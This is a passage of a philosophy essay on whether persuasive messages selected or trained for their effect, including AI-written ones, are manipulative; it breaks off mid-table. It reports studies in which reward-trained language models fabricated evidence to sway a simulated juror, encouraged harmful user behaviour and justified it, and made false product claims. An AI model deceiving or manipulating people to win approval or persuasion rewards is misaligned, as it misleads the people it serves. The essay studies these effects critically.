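A critic of the office could reply that pure arguments from known premises are rare outside mathematics. Ben takes at least the letter's medical claims on trust, and he hardly needs help getting from them to booking an appointment, so most of what the letter gives him is testimony. Even its layout may work as testimony, if he assumes the heart is listed first because somebody thought it the most serious point.

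This is a good reply, because it means that origins matter in nearly every real letter. A figure has to come from a count, a medical claim from someone who knew or checked, and an expression of worry from someone who is worried. But these are not the origins that matter in process-based accounts, since none of them requires the sender to have picked the wording in order to reveal reasons. The sentence about the heart had the right origin before the test began, and the test only decided whether Ben would receive it, whereas an invented percentage would have had the wrong origin even if the office had sent its first draft without testing it.

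The comparison with forgery therefore applies at most to the order of the points in Ben's letter. If he took that order as a doctor's judgement about what matters to a man of 70, he was mistaken. The heart came first because that version of the letter got the most sign-ups. Whether this makes the letter manipulative depends partly on how much the mistake affected his decision. It probably had very little effect, since he would have worried about his heart wherever the letter had mentioned it.

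## The comparison with doping in a fair contest

Someone can accept that nothing in Ben's letter is forged and still feel that it won him over unfairly. A sprinter who takes steroids really does run faster, and nobody has tampered with the stopwatch, but most people think she shouldn't keep her medal. On this comparison, testing 200 variants gave the letter an unfair advantage, as steroids do for the sprinter.

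The comparison needs a contest, and there are two that it could mean. One is between persuaders. Suppose a group that opposes the vaccine also writes to Ben, and its only writer is a volunteer who sends him her first draft. She might complain that the office beat her with staff and software rather than with better reasons. Ben's role in this contest is to decide who wins, not to compete.

The other contest is between the office and Ben's own judgement. The office practised on thousands of patients like him, while he had no training and, unlike a boxer, didn't agree to a contest or know there was one. But a boxing match usually has a loser, and a patient who comes to believe something true and useful hasn't lost anything. Clara, whom the misleading letter frightened, has a better complaint, and so does anyone who buys a worthless supplement. Receiver-side accounts already cover these complaints.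 The volunteer's complaint is different, because she could object to the office's head start even if Ben read both letters carefully.

### Debate as a test of ideas

Her complaint matters to other people if they are supposed to learn something from the result of the contest. John Milton thought people could learn from the result of an open debate. In *Areopagitica* (1644), he attacked a law that required a licence for printing and asked who ever knew truth "put to the worse, in a free and open encounter". He added that truth needs no stratagems to win, and that error uses them to defend itself against it.

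John Stuart Mill was less confident, and in *On Liberty* (1859) he called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. He defended open debate because a silenced opinion may be true or partly true, and because people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the grounds for them. He thought the only safeguard for our beliefs is a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded. That invitation offers little protection if a well-tested defence of a false belief can defeat a sound but clumsy disproof.

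One objection is that argument shouldn't be a contest. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says he would rather be refuted than refute someone else, because losing a false belief is the greater benefit. If two people are trying to find something out together, neither can win unfairly, because there is nothing to win. This describes friends working through a problem well, but elections and trials do have winners, and listeners often have to decide by asking who made the better case. A letter is also a poor place for joint inquiry. Neither the office nor Anna's doctor was ever going to reconsider the vaccine because of what Ben or Anna thought.

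### What is wrong with doping

The simplest objection to doping is that it breaks the rules. Athletes who enter a race accept its rules, so a runner who secretly takes a banned drug cheats the others. The office and the volunteer never agreed to shared rules, so this objection doesn't apply to them. It would apply to a contestant in a debating championship who repeated an AI's words from a hidden earpiece.

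A harder question is why a sport should have such a rule. One answer is that drugs give an unfair advantage. The bioethicist Thomas Murray points out in the Hastings Center briefing *Sports Enhancement* that an athlete who dopes puts pressure on the others, who may otherwise lose to someone less talented or less dedicated. But better coaches are an advantage too, and nobody bans them. Robert Simon, in "Good Competition and Drug-Enhanced Performance" (1984), looked for the difference in the nature of competition, which he saw as a mutually acceptable quest for excellence through challenge, in which people test one another. If drugs decide the result, the winner may only be the athlete whose body responds best to them.

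Similarly, in a contest of opinions, some positions benefit more from testing than others. "Protect your grandchildren" will probably make a catchier letter than "the evidence is mixed", however many drafts each side writes. Someone who thinks the evidence is mixed therefore has a reason to resent testing even if she can afford it.

The Hastings Center briefing also mentions that a rich team isn't allowed to bribe the umpire, even though it could probably outbid its opponents. The volunteer's complaint is closer to this than to doping. Steroids make a sprinter faster without affecting the stopwatch, whereas the winning letter may contain no better reasons than its rivals and only affect how Ben scores the letters. Influencing an umpire isn't always corrupt, though. A tennis player who points to the mark where the ball landed helps the umpire get the call right, and a letter that is easier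 to understand helps Ben in the same way.

Murray objects to doping mainly because it undermines the purpose of sport, which in his view is to identify and celebrate natural talent and dedication (*Good Sport*, 2018). In *"Natural" Talents and Dedication*, Murray (2018) says that the organisers of every competition have to choose which of the many factors affecting performance they want to be decisive, and then reduce the effect of the rest. Swimming's governing body banned buoyant full-body suits because results had come to depend too much on the suits. Athletics accepted fibreglass poles for vaulting because vaulters still needed speed, strength and agility.

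Debates differ in what we hope will decide them. A tournament exists to show skill, and the organisers usually assign the sides, so nobody thinks the winning side must be right. In a public dispute about a vaccine, we hope the better reasons will decide the outcome. Natural eloquence is then as much of a problem as software, since a gifted speaker can win with a bad case. Murray's respect for talent therefore doesn't carry over to public debate, but we can still ask his question about what we hope will be decisive. Testing is like the fibreglass pole if it mainly helps good reasons come across, and like the swimsuit if it helps any case, good or bad.

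One of the briefing's examples favours the office. Suppose a fairly harmless drug steadied neurosurgeons' hands, so that their patients recovered faster. We would then ask whether surgeons had a duty to take it. Clinics write to patients about flu to prevent illness, so their work is more like surgery than sport, and if testing prevents more illness, perhaps the office ought to test. A critic can rightly reply that surgery doesn't work by changing the patient's mind, but that point concerns Ben's judgement and doesn't show that the volunteer lost unfairly.

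Doping could also start an arms race that leaves everyone worse off. Chwang argues this from game theory in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*. Each athlete would most like to be the only one allowed to dope, but would rather have nobody dope than everybody, because a drug that makes everyone faster doesn't improve anyone's ranking. Chwang concludes that large private sports bodies should respect this preference by banning doping, so long as they can enforce the ban.

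Persuaders could get into a similar race. If the office and its opponents each test 200 letters, both pay for the tests and perhaps neither gains any readers. But athletes who dope risk their own health, while the worst harm from a race in persuasion would fall on readers, who would get more letters and be able to trust them less. Persuaders therefore have a weaker reason than athletes to ask for a ban. A ban would also be much harder to enforce. Laboratories can look for drugs in an athlete's blood, but nothing in the wording of Ben's letter shows that anyone tested it.

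### The case for letting everyone do it

*Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton, 2004) took the opposite side. Savulescu and Foddy put the case to a British parliamentary committee in 2006, in a memorandum titled *Why we should allow performance enhancement in sport*. They point out that sport already rewards luck. Eero Mäntyranta, a Finnish Olympic champion in skiing, had a genetic mutation that gave him 40 to 50 percent more red blood cells than average. Other skiers could get a similar benefit from EPO, a hormone that raises the red cell count, but the rules forbid it. They also argue that allowing safe drugs would be fairer to honest athletes, who now lose to cheats, and would not exclude poor countries, since EPO cost about $122 a month and a legal tent that simulates high altitude cost about $7,000.

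Persuaders are just as unequal. Some people are born eloquent, and rich organisations could afford to test their messages long before small ones could. A cheap language model might give the volunteer what only large campaigns used to have, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as a possible benefit for small charities and grassroots activists. But they note that the companies that build and control the models could decide which positions the models argue for, so equal access among users would still leave those companies with power over the result.

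Savulescu and Foddy also have an answer to the problem of enforcement. Since altitude training, a transfusion, EPO or a mutation can all produce the same red cell count, they would exclude any athlete whose count is above a safe limit, whatever the cause. The equivalent for letters is to check whether they are accurate and complete and to ignore their history. These are sensible ways to protect athletes and readers, but they don't help people who want to learn from a contest which athlete is better, or from a debate which side is right.

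### When winning is a sign of being right

The doping comparison is strongest as a claim about what people can infer from a result. Winning a debate is evidence that a position is right only if better reasons make winning more likely.

Suppose two sides argue before an audience and one of them is right. The side that is right scores two more points for its reasons than the other. Each side also adds the roll of a die for its presentation, which has nothing to do with the merits of its case. The higher total wins, and a coin flip settles ties. The right side wins 28 times out of 36, so someone with no previous opinion who hears only the result can be 78 percent confident that the winner is right.

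Now suppose one side writes a hundred drafts and uses the best, which amounts to rolling the die a hundred times and keeping a six. That side always wins if it is right, and still wins 7 times out of 12 if it is wrong. Someone who knows which side did the testing can be only 63 percent confident that it is right if it wins, but can be certain that it is wrong if it loses.

If both sides test, both get a six, and the two extra points for reasons decide every debate. Testing removes the luck, so the result can be more informative when both sides are optimised than when both are unprepared. This assumes that testing helps both sides equally. If instead testing shows that invented facts add three points, and only the wrong side is willing to invent any, the wrong side always wins.

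In his blog post "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" (2017), Scott Alexander distinguishes asymmetric weapons, which are stronger in the hands of people who are right, from symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone. Violence is symmetric, since good people don't punch harder than bad ones, and Alexander thinks rhetoric is too. He considers logical debate asymmetric because the side that is right can generally offer better evidence, though he says this holds under ideal conditions that may never occur. Winning with a symmetric weapon is no evidence that the winner is right.

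It isn't always obvious whether a method of persuasion favours whoever has the facts or can serve anyone. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a historian who claims to set out the facts without spin but picks only those that flatter a favourite figure. McKenna calls this clearly manipulative, even though the historian may be offering reasons. A plain, factual style can serve anyone if nobody supplies the omitted facts, even though it seems to favour whoever has the facts.

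### Champion debaters and canvassers against AI

Facts accounted for much of the persuasion in the contests that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the studies of opinion, each participant talked to one persuader, human or AI, who argued for a fixed position on one of ten British policy issues. The researchers then compared how far the persuaders had moved people. The persuaders never answered one another, so the contest resembled a time trial.

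The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still beat them. Afterwards, 43 of them returned to study it, using a tool that showed how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said instead. They then wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but became only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI did. Training probably won't give persuaders equal access to this advantage, so they would have to use the AI itself to get it.

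The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A limit on length and speed cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and removed its lead over the coached debaters. Such a limit works like the Tour de France's minimum weight for bicycles, which stops the richest teams from buying an advantage on the climbs. The limit would be fair to human debaters, but listeners might not welcome it, since they said they learned more from the unrestricted AI.

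Listeners may not have been good judges of what they learned. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. With so few groups, the gap between those figures isn't strong evidence, and many policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the study can't show that false positions beat true ones. But it suggests that a stream of factual claims is close to a symmetric weapon when listeners can't check them.

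Most of the effect also wore off. Among conversations the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An advantage like this could therefore matter far more the day before a vote than a year before, when it might matter very little.

### Two optimised sides

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model debate a question about a story that the judges had not read. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, against 60 percent with no help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. When the researchers made both debaters more persuasive,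 partly by best-of-n selection, the judges became more accurate. Testing helped the right side more than the wrong one, as it does in the dice game when both sides get a six.

The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The wrong side therefore couldn't simply invent evidence, and invented evidence is what ruins the dice game. Most public debates have no check as reliable as those marks.

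Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on other tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that had to argue for an answer picked at random. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had read something the judges had not, but otherwise the results were mixed. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, though the gain was smaller than in earlier studies.

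The evidence from 2025 is also mixed. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about Covid-19 on which they already had strong views. Debate made them about 10 percent more accurate than a single adviser did, though it helped people with mainstream beliefs much more than sceptics. Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna tested a harsher format, in which one model gave a true answer, another vigorously defended a falsehood, and each spoke only once. The judge, also a model, often accepted the falsehood, and often with confidence. With only one turn, the truthful model cannot rebut a lie after hearing it, so the rules of the debate seem to matter as much as whether the debaters are equal.

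Mill thought people should hear each case from someone who actually believes it, and a model told which side to argue may not believe its case. María Victoria Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured. This gives the correct side of a debate an advantage if the models' opinions are mostly right. But if two copies of the same model share a mistake, the correct side will argue less well, even though the debaters are equally matched.

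### When nobody argues the other side

Most persuasive messages have no opponent. In the original story, Ben got a letter from the office and nothing from anyone else, so he can't compare two sides. The longer the office searched, the less he learns from being convinced by its letter. Similarly, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the researchers trained AI models to win debates against an opponent, but not when they trained a lone adviser to persuade.

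Adding an opposing message doesn't always help. If the office had to enclose an equally well-tested letter against the vaccine, the volunteer couldn't complain of unfairness, but some patients would probably turn down a vaccine that would have protected them. Hearing two optimised sides is most useful when the answer is in doubt and somebody can check what each side says. When the answer is already clear, a second letter mainly makes a bad case more persuasive.

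Lawyers have another way to deal with a missing opponent. In an ordinary trial, each side may argue selectively because the other side will answer. But under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer who appears before a judge without the other side must disclose all the material facts she knows, including those that hurt her client. A similar rule for letters would require the office to give Clara both numbers and tell Ben about any common side effects. Anna's doctor would have to give her the same information, since she also heard from only one side.

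## How selection for effect enters a language model's message

Ben's outreach office had to write to thousands of patients to learn which wording worked. A sender with a language model can select for effect much more easily, either by choosing among the model's drafts of a message or by training the model beforehand on what persuades people. Training relies on comparisons among other messages, often made long before anyone asks for a letter to Ben.

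### Choosing among drafts

Suppose the office asks for 64 letters to Ben and uses best-of-n selection. A reward model ranks the letters by his predicted chance of booking, and the office takes the top one. Patients affect this ranking only through their past reactions, which developers used to train the reward model, so its scores are unreliable for letters unlike those in its training data. The more letters the office requests, the more likely it is to get one that the reward model overrates.

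A live test, like the one that picked Ben's original letter, measures what readers do instead of predicting it, so it takes days or weeks rather than seconds. It can also run without anyone looking at the result, as in Klenk's example of software that automatically publishes the winning web page.

A sender can also have one language model play Ben while another writes to him. The writing model produces a letter, the simulated Ben reports how likely he is to book, and the writing model revises the letter. The software keeps a revision if it scores higher than the best letter so far, and starts the next round from the best letter. It can run hundreds of rounds in an afternoon, so the final letter may be one that the writing model would rarely have written on its first attempt.

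The method works only if the simulated Ben reacts like the real one. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes one way to improve the simulation. The researchers rewarded a language model for reporting the beliefs predicted by several mathematical models of how people change their minds. These included models of an ideal reasoner and of a reasoner whose wishes influence its conclusions. This training makes a simulated reader more realistic only to the extent that the mathematical models describe real people.

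Tailoring a message to one person doesn't always involve selection. If the office adds Ben's age and circumstances to its request and sends whatever the model writes, nobody has compared drafts. Anna's doctor did much the same when she left out missed workdays because Anna is retired. But if the office also gives Ben's details to the reward model, which ranks 64 drafts by how well each should work on him, the office has selected the letter for its effect on Ben in particular.

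### Counting selection in bits

A rough measure of selection is how many times the sender would have to halve the set of drafts to be left with one. Keeping the better of two drafts is one bit of selection, the best of four is two bits, and the best of n is log₂(n) bits. Ben's letter, the best of 200, had about 7.6 bits.

Bits measure how much selection took place, not how much more persuasive it made the message. If the persuasiveness of drafts follows a bell curve and the scores are accurate, the best of 12 drafts will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft, and the best of 200 about 2.7. Choosing from 200 drafts instead of 12 therefore raises selection from 3.6 bits to 7.6 but adds only about one standard deviation of persuasiveness, which is very little if the drafts are nearly alike. If the scores are pure noise, selection adds nothing, as when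 one of 200 equally good letters gets the top score by chance.

Bits of selection add up over a conversation. A system that chooses among 12 replies at each of seven turns applies about 25 bits of selection, the same as writing about 36 million whole conversations and keeping one. Choosing turn by turn might not work as well, though, because the best reply now can lead to a worse conversation later.

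A stricter measure looks at how selection changes the probability of each letter. For every letter the office might end up sending, we can ask how many times selection has doubled its probability, and then average over the letters the office actually sends. This is called the KL divergence, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes a proof that for best-of-n selection it is at most

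ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

in units based on natural logarithms. For 64 drafts that comes to about 4.6 bits rather than 6. The difference arises because the best of 64 random drafts isn't always among the best 1 in 64 that the model could write. More than a third of the time, all 64 fall short of that.

### Training the author

To fine-tune a model on successful messages, developers compare existing messages or conversations, keep the ones after which readers changed their minds most, and adjust the model until it tends to imitate them. All of this happens before the model writes to Ben.

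Reinforcement learning is training that makes high-scoring replies more probable. One common version compares several replies to the same request and favours those that score above the group's average. The score can measure persuasion, such as how far a listener's belief moved, or approval, such as a rater's opinion of which of two replies is better. Approval is also an effect on a reader, but a rater may approve of a reply because it is accurate, clear or flattering to her.

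*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained a system to ask for donations in simulated conversations, tailoring its messages to an estimate of the listener's personality at each turn. The rewards came from programs that predicted whether listeners would agree to donate, how much they would give and whether they would change their minds. The programs predicted donation amounts and changes of mind better than chance, but not agreement. The version that collected the most in simulation still used all three predictions, so a score can help shape a system's messages even if it is nearly useless as a prediction.

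Selection during training cannot be measured by a simple count like log₂(n). The developers could add up every comparison the software made, but the total would mean little. One adjustment can undo another, each also affects the model's answers to requests outside the comparisons, and none of the comparisons included the letter that Ben receives. Keeping the best tenth of a set of old conversations is 3.3 bits of selection on those conversations, but that figure does not apply to the new ones a fine-tuned model writes.

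Researchers can still use the KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it to relate best-of-n selection to reinforcement learning that limits how far the model may move. If a trained model readily writes a letter that it would have written only once in a billion attempts before training, then training has doubled the letter's probability about 30 times. Best-of-n selection would need roughly a billion drafts to do the same. But the divergence differs from one request to the next, and measuring it requires access to the model both before and after training. It also includes everything else training changed, such as politeness or layout.

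### Prompting, fine-tuning and selection compared

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several of these routes in three 2025 studies, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. British adults recruited online rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the groups' final ratings. The studies covered 707 issues and involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

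The researchers assigned eight instructions at random. The instruction to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Two methods from research on human campaigners, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

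The researchers tested fine-tuning and selection, separately and together, on a small and a large version of Llama, Meta's openly available model. Without either method, the two models moved opinion by 7.3 points on average. Selection increased this by nearly a third. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, and combining the methods gave no significant extra benefit. Selection raised the small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

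One possible reason fine-tuning failed is that a conversation's success depends on the listener as well as the model. If some participants were easy to persuade, the successful conversations would include many ordinary ones, and a model trained to imitate them would learn little about persuasion. This problem affects reward-model selection less, because it compares different replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

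Selection helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 much less. It added 0.63 points on average to a baseline of 9.8, even though the researchers raised the number of candidates from 12 to 20, or 4.3 bits per turn, in the last study. They suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model with little to choose between. They also think their method understates what selection can do, because all the candidates at each turn followed the same instruction, and replies to different instructions would have varied more.

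Personalisation added 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried putting the participant's views in the instructions, fine-tuning on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. None of these added more than one point. Conversation mattered more. Compared with a single 200-word message, conversation made GPT-4o 41 percent more persuasive and GPT-4.5 52 percent more persuasive, so a letter is a fairly weak way to use these models. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

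The researchers also used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate the claims' accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81 percent scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed together.

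| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 over the basic instruction | 62%, against 78% with other instructions (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| Fine-tuning the Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.26, possibly chance | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Reward-model selection with the Llama models | +2.32 | Down 2.2 percentage points |
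| Moving from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the March 2025 version | +3.50 | Down 12.5 percentage points |

The extra false claims don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims than it did under the ordinary instruction to supply facts, but it was no more persuasive and possibly slightly less so. Across the studies, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

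Models became more persuasive mainly by making more claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the research, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it adds more of them. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* the number of claims and selection *of* false ones, much as his toy selected for small balls and collected green ones because the small balls were green. This is somewhat reassuring about the motives behind such systems, but it does little for someone who believes a false claim.

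The researchers also estimated the effect of a sender using every method at once. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the language model, instruction and other methods used. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4. They contained 22.5 checkable claims each, against an average of 5.6, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, against 16 percent.

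### A prosecutor trained on a simulated juror

Reinforcement learning can push a model much further. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 real cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and tested them on another 100. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak. Another language model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each turn. The reward was

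final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × a score for correct format

so apart from the format, the prosecutor's only goal was to change the juror's mind.

The researchers gave one version of the juror a 10 percent starting probability of convicting. Before training, a prosecutor built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 raised this by 49 percentage points on average, and one built on the 8-billion-parameter version raised it by 37. After 100 rounds of training, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96 percent.

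The models did this partly by inventing evidence. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the models to lie. They also made up more when playing a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to go with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so the reward made no distinction between honest and dishonest methods. The fixed list of evidence also fits AISI's suggestion, since a prosecutor who has used all the real evidence can add more only by making it up.

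Some of the fabricated claims may not have been lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing these claims as false when the researchers asked about them. This is a problem for accounts of manipulation that require an intention to mislead, but not for the definition of selection for effect. A false claim can be in a speech because similar speeches moved the juror, whether or not anything in the prosecutor represents the claim as false.

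There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The same model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so any blind spots could affect both. There were also no human jurors, and only some of what the prosecutors learned about moving this juror is likely to work on people. For example, with training they increasingly pressed the juror with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". That may work on a program whose task is to report a belief, but a person on a jury would probably find it odd.

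A single score at the end of a trial also doesn't show which speech persuaded the juror. If the juror is persuaded by the second speech, training still rewards the first and the third. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, addressed this by scoring every turn. They calculated three measures of the simulated listener's state of mind from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The listener didn't learn during training. Training can then select particular moves in a conversation, and depends less on whether the whole conversation went well.

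### Which messages count as selected for effect

In the contrastive test, we ask why the reader got this wording rather than another. Suppose a language model produced Ben's letter by each of these routes.

| How the office got the letter | Why Ben got this wording rather than another | Selected for its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Live test | It got the most bookings | Yes |
| Best-of-n selection by predicted persuasion | It had the highest predicted effect | Yes |
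| Rewriting for a simulated reader | Its revisions did better with the simulated reader | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive messages | The model had learned to imitate messages that worked on others | Only through training |
| Reinforcement learning on persuasion | Training had made wording like this more probable because it persuaded | Only through training |
| Reinforcement learning on approval | Training had made wording like this more probable because raters liked it | Only through training, and for approval |
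| Adding Ben's details to the request | The model happened to write it for someone like him | No |
| Asking the model to be convincing | The model happened to write it when asked to be convincing | No |

The live test is the clearest case of selection for effect, but only for patients who get the letter after it has won. A patient in the test batch may have received exactly the same words before anyone knew they would win. Her letter was one of 200 and came to her at random, so it had not yet been selected for its effect.

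With best-of-n selection, a letter can win without anyone at the office having formed an expectation about it. The definition covers wording that somebody expected to move people, and a reward model isn't a person. But the office used the reward model to pick letters that would work, and on Millikan's theory a letter gets its function from the procedure that produced it. The same reasoning applies to the simulated reader. If a phrase wins only because of a quirk in the software, the letter still has the function of moving Ben, though it fails to move him.

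Letters that owe their wording only to training are harder to classify, because nobody compared them with anything. They are worded as they are partly because similar messages persuaded other people, but that doesn't settle whether a letter nobody has scored was also selected to persuade. Training meant to make a model more persuasive can also have little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on conversations chosen because they had persuaded people, and the resulting models were hardly more persuasive than before.

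A message from a model that is only asked to be convincing fails the test because no step in producing it compares wordings by their effect. The request makes persuasive-sounding words more probable, but the model doesn't reject a letter for being less effective. This holds only for the simplest use of a model. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. If a model drafts three openings in its reasoning and keeps the one it rates most persuasive, it has done what the nurse did when she tried out openings in her head, and the letter has about 1.6 bits of selection. A clerk who asks for a second letter and sends the more gripping one adds one bit.

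The instruction may also have been chosen because it did well in a test. After reading Hackenburg and colleagues, a campaigner might tell a model to pack its letter with facts because that instruction persuaded people most. The letter's style was then selected for effect, although nobody selected its particular sentences that way.

Outsiders often can't tell which row a message belongs in. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than Hackenburg and colleagues got from any of their own methods. They couldn't see how OpenAI had changed the model's training between the two versions. If the developers had rewarded persuasion, the model's letters would belong with those selected through training. If they had rewarded something else, such as long and detailed answers, persuasiveness may have been only a by-product.

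## Whether a message inherits the purpose its model was trained for

Suppose the outreach office stops testing letters on patients and instead trains a language model on the results of its old tests until the model's letters get more bookings than they used to. Edith, who is 70, then joins the clinic. A clerk gives the model the facts about flu and the vaccine and asks for a letter to her. The model writes one letter in one pass, and the clerk posts it. Every word is true. It opens with the risk to the heart and ends "There is a dose here for you until Friday."

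The model writes the way it does because earlier wordings influenced earlier patients, although nobody chose this letter over other drafts or predicted how Edith would react to it. In 2024, Klenk treated training generative AI for influence as a possible future use. Hackenburg et al. and Wei et al. have since trained models this way, so we need to know whether a letter like Edith's counts as selected for its effect.

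### The case for inheritance

A newly hatched bird has never flown, and its wings were not chosen from among several pairs. They are still for flying, because the bird has them as a result of its ancestors flying with theirs. The last line of Edith's letter seems similar. Letters that told patients a dose was there for them got more bookings, and training made the model more likely to write that way, so the line is there because similar lines had increased bookings.

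The model may never have written that exact sentence before, so the sentence is hard to call a copy. But Millikan's theory also covers new products of something that has a function. A cuttlefish that settles on a chessboard takes on a pattern that perhaps no cuttlefish has shown before. The pattern is still for hiding, because the cuttlefish's skin has the function of producing patterns that hide it. In the same way, Edith's letter is for getting bookings, because the office trained the model to produce letters that get them.

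Denying that a message inherits its model's purpose would also make selection easy to hide. The office could test 200 letters once, train a model on the results, and then send every future patient a letter that nobody had tested. Anyone who objected to how the office chose Ben's letter would probably object to this too, since patients' reactions still shape what Edith reads. A defender of the office could answer that this objection applies to the training and doesn't settle how to judge each letter.

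None of this requires the model to intend anything. Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg, and thinks whatever was wrong with Othello's beliefs would be just as wrong in that version.

### The case against

People also learn to speak from what works. Suppose a woman sells cars on commission for ten years and then becomes a nurse. Her customers taught her to sound warm, use short sentences and pause before the important point. She now uses these skills to help a patient understand his diagnosis, and few people would call her explanation a sales pitch. Aristotle's remark about the sophist seems to apply, since what counts is her purpose in using the skills now.

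Similarly, the content of Edith's letter depended on the prompt. The clerk supplied the facts, and if he had asked for a list of side effects in order of seriousness, the model would presumably have written one.

This seems right about much of the letter but not all of it. The nurse may still use a patient's first name in every other sentence because that once helped her sell cars. She can also notice that she is pressing a patient too hard, and stop. The comparison assumes that a model can check its habits in a similar way.

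An experiment with simulated users gives some reason to doubt this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. The model had already had safety training, but after a few rounds of training on these ratings, it encouraged the users to do what they had described.

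The researchers then had a model trained this way write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not involved any written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not show how a model arrives at its reply. Even so, the comparison with the nurse depends on reasoning that can correct a habit, and here the model used its reasoning to justify the habit.

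### Inheritance by feature

The argument for inheritance is convincing about the last line of Edith's letter but not about the facts. The sensible conclusion is that a message inherits the purpose of the training only in those features that the training made more probable because they moved people.

The second condition matters because training also picks up by-products. Suppose the clerk who wrote the most successful old letters always called the clinic "the surgery". The model now uses that word too, although it never led anyone to book. In Sober's terms, there was selection of the word but not selection for it.

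Anyone with copies of the model from before and after the training can test the first condition. Suppose they give each copy the clerk's request 1,000 times, and the line about a dose appears in 40 letters before training and 800 after. If training only ever adds the line, it explains 760 of the 800, so there is a 95 percent chance that Edith's letter owes the line to training. In general, the share that training explains is

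1 − (rate before ÷ rate after)

They can also compare the probabilities the two copies give each word of Edith's letter. Where the probabilities are nearly the same, the training had little effect on the wording.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures from an experiment in a simulated shop. A customer asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as a phone that supports 5G. The assistant can see the product records, but the customer can see only the prices. In each scenario, the record of the cheapest product shows that it has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or leaves the feature blank. The researchers ran 1,200 scenarios of each type on a small Llama model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded customer satisfaction. The last column of the table applies the formula to their results.

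| What the record showed | Replies claiming the feature, before training | Replies claiming the feature, after training | Share of the later claims that training explains |
|---|---|---|---|
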